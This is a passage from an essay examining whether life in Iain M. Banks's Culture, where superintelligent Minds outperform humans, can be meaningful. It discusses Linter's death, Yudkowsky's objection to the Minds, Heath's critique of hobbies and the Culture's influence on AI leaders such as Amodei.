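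Defenders of the custom reply that a considered wish to die deserves trust. On Earth such a wish may be a symptom of poverty, pain or depression, but the Culture has dealt with all of these, so removing the wish would mean tampering with a healthy mind. The Culture's Minds consider it taboo even to read someone's thoughts without permission. The critics answer that the change could be voluntary, and that it would be strange for so many people to refuse it if they knew they could stop feeling ennui.

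Cold storage is also dangerous because whoever holds a recorded mind a thousand years from now could run a billion copies of it in agony, and the person recorded could do nothing to stop them. The virtual hells in *Surface Detail* show that some societies in Banks's universe would do something close to this. Still, many people in the Culture keep backups while they are alive, so they must consider the risk small.

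Nobody has lived for five hundred years, so nobody knows what it would do to a person. Emotions might wear out while there was still plenty left to do, in a way that's as hard for us to imagine as a midlife crisis is for a ten-year-old. This makes Banks's guess about boredom reasonable, but the critics are right that it doesn't explain why a society with the Culture's medicine would leave boredom untreated. Their objection is weaker against the essay's reason, that a good life should have an end. Someone who believes this isn't ill, and a cure for boredom would give them no reason to change their mind.

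## Can such a life have meaning when the Minds do everything better?

In "A Few Notes", Banks wrote that the Culture generally regards the question "What is the meaning of life?" as meaningless. He thought an answer would require a moral framework beyond the only one people can understand without superstition. "We make our own meanings," he concluded, "whether we like it or not." If that is right, a Mind can't give people a purpose or take theirs away by being better at things.

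Feeling useful depends partly on being needed. Banks thought people hate to feel useless, so the Culture can adjust how much supervision its factories need to match the number of people who want to supervise. A supervisor who knew this might doubt that the factory needed them. Lifelong education also regularly reminds people that others no less worthy are still suffering, and that earlier generations had to work for the comfort they enjoy. But Banks relied mainly on Contact to make people feel useful. Without its good works, he wrote, humans would find merely enjoying themselves "a slightly empty existence". Contact lets them feel "vicariously useful".

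Contact is a small part of the Culture, and the average citizen rarely meets one of its ships. Most people therefore feel useful vicariously, through Contact's work, much as a taxpayer might take pride in their country's foreign aid. Banks was inconsistent about whether machines share the need to feel useful. In the appendix to *Consider Phlebas*, both humans and machines have the urge not to feel useless, but in the later essay a desire for experience largely replaces it in the machines, so Contact mainly meets a human need.

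In his interview with Roberts, Banks admitted that at its worst this makes the Culture resemble the lady of the manor taking bread and sweetmeats to the villagers. He still thought it better than nothing. The lady's family might have helped make the villagers poor, he said, whereas the Culture did nothing to cause the troubles it tries to relieve. Roberts reminded him that the Culture causes a civil war in *Look to Windward*. Banks replied that this was a nearly unique mistake, which the Culture admits and learns from.

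Art in the Culture doesn't have to be useful. Banks told Roberts that creativity matters a lot there, but only at what we would call an amateur level. People make things because they enjoy it and find it fulfilling, rather than to impress rivals or potential lovers with their brilliance, since they know that "almost any Mind could do it better".

In his speech about the obsolete individual in *The Player of Games*, as Norman quotes it, Gurgeh also makes the bleaker claim that no one person can have a real effect any more. He turns out to be wrong about himself. He travels to the Empire of Azad, which chooses its rulers through an intricate game, and beats the emperor at it. This defeat brings down the empire's entire social structure, as the philosopher Joseph Heath notes in *Why the Culture Wins* (2017). But Gurgeh has this effect abroad, as part of a plan by Special Circumstances, so his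 remark still looks accurate about life within the Culture.

### Linter and Sma

*The State of the Art* contains Banks's fullest argument about whether a comfortable life can be meaningful. Linter, the crew member who gives up his alterations to stay on Earth, ages as we do. His friend Diziet Sma, who narrates the story, visits him over several months. Norman describes how she sees him begin to stoop, his forehead become lined and his hands shake.

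Linter tells Sma that he feels alive for a change. If he died tomorrow, he says, the last few months would have been worth it. He knows that staying is risky, "but that's the whole point". On Sma's last day on Earth, muggers stab him. Culture drones are watching and could easily get him to a ship in time. Linter raises a hand and says something that Sma doesn't catch. Norman takes the gesture to mean that he wants no help, and Linter dies.

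Sma feels guilty afterwards. She decides that the guilt comes from a myth that people on Earth take for reality, that a life needs suffering to be authentic, and not from having gone along with his plan. She thinks Culture people who complain that they never have to suffer are inventing a worry when they should be glad of their lives. Norman reads her as saying that people who had no choice about suffering made up stories to help them bear it, and that these stories lose their point once the suffering can stop.

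Linter's choice shows that someone can value risk and a short life enough to die for them. Banks's principle that we make our own meanings supports Linter, who has plainly made his. But he hasn't shown that the people he left behind lead empty lives. He also chose his danger, and until the end he could have called the Culture for help, which nobody born on Earth could do. He lived this way for only a few months, and some of what he felt may have been novelty that would have worn off.

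Sma's argument also has a gap, because showing that a belief began as a consolation doesn't show that it is false. Her experience is also unrepresentative, since her work for Contact is one of the few jobs in which a Culture person is directly useful. Her argument works better against people who recommend suffering to others. If hardship gave life its value, it would be wrong to relieve anyone's hardship, and even Linter doesn't believe that.

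Banks agreed with her. Norman reports that Banks answered "No" when *New Humanist* magazine asked him in 2012 whether the messy struggle, with its scarcity and crime, is what makes life worthwhile.

Ziller, a composer from outside the Culture in *Look to Windward*, thinks the Culture's people know that something is missing. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes his complaint that their lives are "so hollow" that they recreate the terrors their ancestors worked to abolish. The people in that novel who refuse backups and take up dangerous sports fit his description. So do the people in *Use of Weapons* who, as Norman mentions, catch a cold on purpose to find out what it is like. But people on Earth who have enough to eat also climb mountains, and we don't usually conclude that comfort has made their lives hollow.

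### Yudkowsky's objection to the Minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, regards the Culture as the standard for other fictional utopias to surpass. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he complains that the Culture's people share their world with the Minds, but he doesn't think they need more suffering.

Yudkowsky begins with smaller faults. The Culture has extremely complicated games, but their results don't last or become part of anyone's life story. When people want something, they ask a Mind, which provides it instead of telling them to work out how to get it themselves. Nobody has much reason to become stronger or cleverer. Yudkowsky thinks it obvious that people ought to grow into Minds over time, yet they seem to get no smarter with age, and they die after about four centuries. He suspects that these two facts are connected, though he doesn't argue for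 it. The idea is plausible, since people who can no longer grow might well feel finished. Some Culture people have their personalities copied into machines before death, but this is far from growing into a Mind.

Yudkowsky's main objection starts from Narnia. In C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, four children help the lion Aslan against the White Witch, but Aslan defeats her and could have done so without them. Yudkowsky thinks the Minds likewise take the role of main character from the people of the Culture. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer the same health, wealth, freedom and long life without the Minds. If someone protests that the Minds make all this possible, he replies that this person has admitted to tolerating the Minds for their benefits, which is different from being glad of them.

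He then turns to Contact. People need others to need them, he argues, and the Minds don't need people. Good works can't meet that need, because the Minds could do them better and faster. A civilisation that lives to rescue others will also have nothing left to live for once it runs out of victims. If life were only about removing suffering, he writes, "you might as well eliminate life and be done". He quotes the claim in *Consider Phlebas* that good works were the "sole justification" for the Culture's easy life. He calls this position unstable because that life is either good enough to justify itself or needs to change.

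His remedies are to keep superintelligences out of human pursuits, or to change the emotions of human-level people so they don't feel overshadowed. For the real world, he proposed making the first superintelligence non-conscious if possible. People alive now could then grow at a pace that suited them and decide later what other minds to create.

The Culture won't run out of people to help any time soon. Banks wrote that tens of thousands of species in the galaxy might one day develop space travel, and Contact has been at work for millennia. But a society that gets its sense of purpose from helping others has an interest in somebody needing help, which makes the comparison with the lady of the manor more uncomfortable than Banks acknowledged. Yudkowsky's either-or is a weaker objection to the essay than to the novel, because in the essay Banks no longer called good works the Culture's sole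 justification. He said that people would find life slightly empty without them, and a slightly empty life can still be well worth living.

### Do the humans and the Minds need each other?

One reader commented under the essay that Yudkowsky had overlooked how much humans need the Minds. The reader argued that people who want power and glory have destroyed many past civilisations, and that without the Minds somebody would sooner or later seize the Culture. This is a good reason not to remove the Minds while leaving everything else as it is. But it isn't a reason for the guardian to be conscious or so prominent, and Yudkowsky's own plan already includes a superintelligence that is neither. Nor does it make humans feel needed, and if anything it makes their dependence on the Minds more one-sided.

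The same reader pointed out that a handful of humans in the novels can reliably make the right decision, and that the Culture greatly respects them. One is Fal 'Ngeestra in *Consider Phlebas*, whom Norman describes as someone the Culture consults on intractable problems. But the Culture has trillions of people, and the question of meaning remains for the rest of them.

The reader also suggested that the Minds might gain by trading with humans, as a rich country can gain by trading with one that is worse at making everything. Another reader replied that this argument fails if Minds and humans need the same raw materials. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets a year, and a human can make one of either. Two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. A Mind and a human can produce only 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, so anyone who cared only about output would use the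 human's matter to build another Mind.

Banks's answer was that humans give the Minds a reason to live and something to do, regardless of what the humans produce. This contradicts Yudkowsky's premise that the Minds don't need people. But it may not comfort anyone who feels useless, because we need our pets in much the same way, and most people hope to be needed for something they do.

Under Yudkowsky's alternative, in which people can grow into Minds, somebody will get there first and overshadow the rest. He suggested that people's subjective time could run at different speeds, so that nobody would pull too far ahead. Someone objected that this would split society, because people living at different speeds would struggle to interact. It would also require an authority that controls how fast everyone experiences time, and such an authority might overshadow people at least as much as the Minds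 do.

Other readers didn't share Yudkowsky's wish to be a main character. One said he would welcome the Minds for the sake of variety, and wouldn't be the main character with or without them. Another complained that Yudkowsky was only stating his intuitions. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't know how to argue about final values except by sharing the mental images that bring out a preference. He may be right, but then his essay will mostly persuade people who already feel as he does about Aslan.

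The most helpful reply came from a reader who recalled a scene in *Look to Windward* in which Ziller asks a Mind whether it could write music as beautiful as his. The Mind says it could, fairly easily, but that this takes nothing away from his achievement. It compares composing to climbing a mountain when a helicopter could reach the top. Another person added that people still hold chess tournaments, although computers play better.

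The comparison with the mountaineer works for music, chess and climbing, because much of their value lies in doing them, but not for Contact's good works, which Banks thought people needed as well. If a Mind could save more lives than a human agent, then letting the human do the job to feel useful would lead to more deaths, and an agent who knew this would have little to be proud of.

### Can games and hobbies be enough?

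Heath doubts that the comparison works even for amateurs. He argues that hobbies may be fun but can't give a life meaning, because they are optional and nothing would change if you stopped.

Heath thinks this is part of a wider problem with choice. In traditional societies people took their identity from their family, sex and social position. In modern ones they take it largely from what they choose, such as a career or a partner, though their talents and circumstances limit those choices. Culture people can choose their sex, looks, skills and length of life. Heath asks what basis they have for preferring one path to another when every limit is gone. He thinks people in our own societies commonly escape this crisis either by returning to a traditional identity or by treating freedom itself as the highest value and trying to bring it to everyone else.

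Linter's choice resembles the return to tradition, since he takes on all the limits of an ordinary human life. Heath sees Contact as the missionary alternative. It gives the Culture a purpose and spreads its values, so he concludes that the Culture "exists only to reproduce itself", although its people sincerely believe they are doing good. This would explain why the war with the Idirans was so terrible, with more than 851 billion casualties, since defeat would have deprived either side of the belief that gave its members a purpose. It also explains Horza, the mercenary in *Consider Phlebas*, who fights for religious fanatics because their lives at least seem serious to him.

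Heath's account of Contact fits the novels only in part. Banks wrote that Contact tries not to turn other societies into "miniature versions of the Culture", and in *The State of the Art* it decides not even to reveal itself to Earth. But Tsoldrin Beychae, a retired politician in *Use of Weapons*, suspects that the Culture wants other people to be like it, which supports Heath's account, and Banks evidently knew the charge was serious.

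His argument about hobbies is too broad. Having a child is also optional in the Culture, but it would matter enormously to the child if a parent simply stopped being one. The same is true of friends and lovers. The Minds in *Excession* are far cleverer than Genar-Hofoen, but they can't replace him for Dajeil. This may also be the best answer to Yudkowsky. People can need one another even when nobody needs their work, because they want a particular person rather than the best performer.

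In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would remain for people to do if superintelligence went well. His summary of the book describes a "post-instrumental" condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. This is close to life in the Culture, though the summary doesn't mention Banks. Boucher and McAvan describe his utopia as one in which people mostly play while they search for the meaning of life.

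Bostrom also supposes that human nature would become fully malleable, but the Culture doesn't go that far. Its people change their bodies and moods but keep the urge not to feel useless, which they could presumably remove. Removing it would be Yudkowsky's remedy of giving people different emotions. One of his readers was willing to have anyone who needed to be needed change in this way, and would himself be content to be left in peace in the Culture. Banks never explained why the Culture's people don't remove the urge. One reason might be that it benefits others, since a Culture content to be useless would have less reason to help anyone.

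### The Culture in the debate about AI

The Culture has become a common reference point for people who build AI. Boucher and McAvan list Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg among its admirers, along with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who has called it "the best picture" of life after human-level AI. Boucher and McAvan argue that such readers mistake a deliberately ambivalent work for a blueprint, and that the novels can make rule by superintelligent machines look harmless and beyond politics, even though Ziller and Horza question it. They also concede that Banks clearly preferred the Culture to its critics, whose search for something absolute tends to end badly. The admirers are therefore less mistaken than Boucher and McAvan suggest, at least about whether Banks thought such a life worth having.

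In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, used Gurgeh's victory over the emperor in *The Player of Games* to illustrate the idea that fairness, cooperation, curiosity and autonomy tend to win out over ruthless competition. He attributed this to the moral force of a great many small decisions and thought that AI could speed up the process. Boucher and McAvan wrongly present him as saying that the Culture wins because it uses AI. The novel isn't evidence for Amodei's idea, since Banks decided who would win the game.

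Parts of his forecast would bring human life closer to the Culture's. He guessed that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. This might double the human lifespan to about 150, which is still less than half of a normal Culture life. It might also give people control over their weight, appearance and reproduction, which he called "biological freedom". Many people alive today might then survive long enough to live as long as they liked, though he stressed that biology might not permit it. However, he didn't want people to rely on machines for everything, as they do in the Culture, and he doubted that governments should hand their economic policy to an AI.

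Amodei thought it very likely a mistake to believe that a task is pointless because an AI could do it better. Most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He might spend a day trying to cycle up a mountain faster, and it hardly matters to him that someone else is much quicker. He expected meaning to come mostly from relationships, and thought people could still spend years on difficult projects that nobody needed. He admitted he had no clear answers, and found it harder to say how people would make a living.

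This is close to what Banks said about art. But most people who cycle for pleasure today are also useful to somebody, at work or at home, so we can infer little from their contentment about how they would feel if nobody needed their work. Amodei acknowledged that people may draw meaning from the economic value they produce, and expected that value to disappear in the long run. He suggested relationships and a sense of accomplishment as other sources of meaning. Banks gave his characters plenty of both but still thought they would want to be useful.
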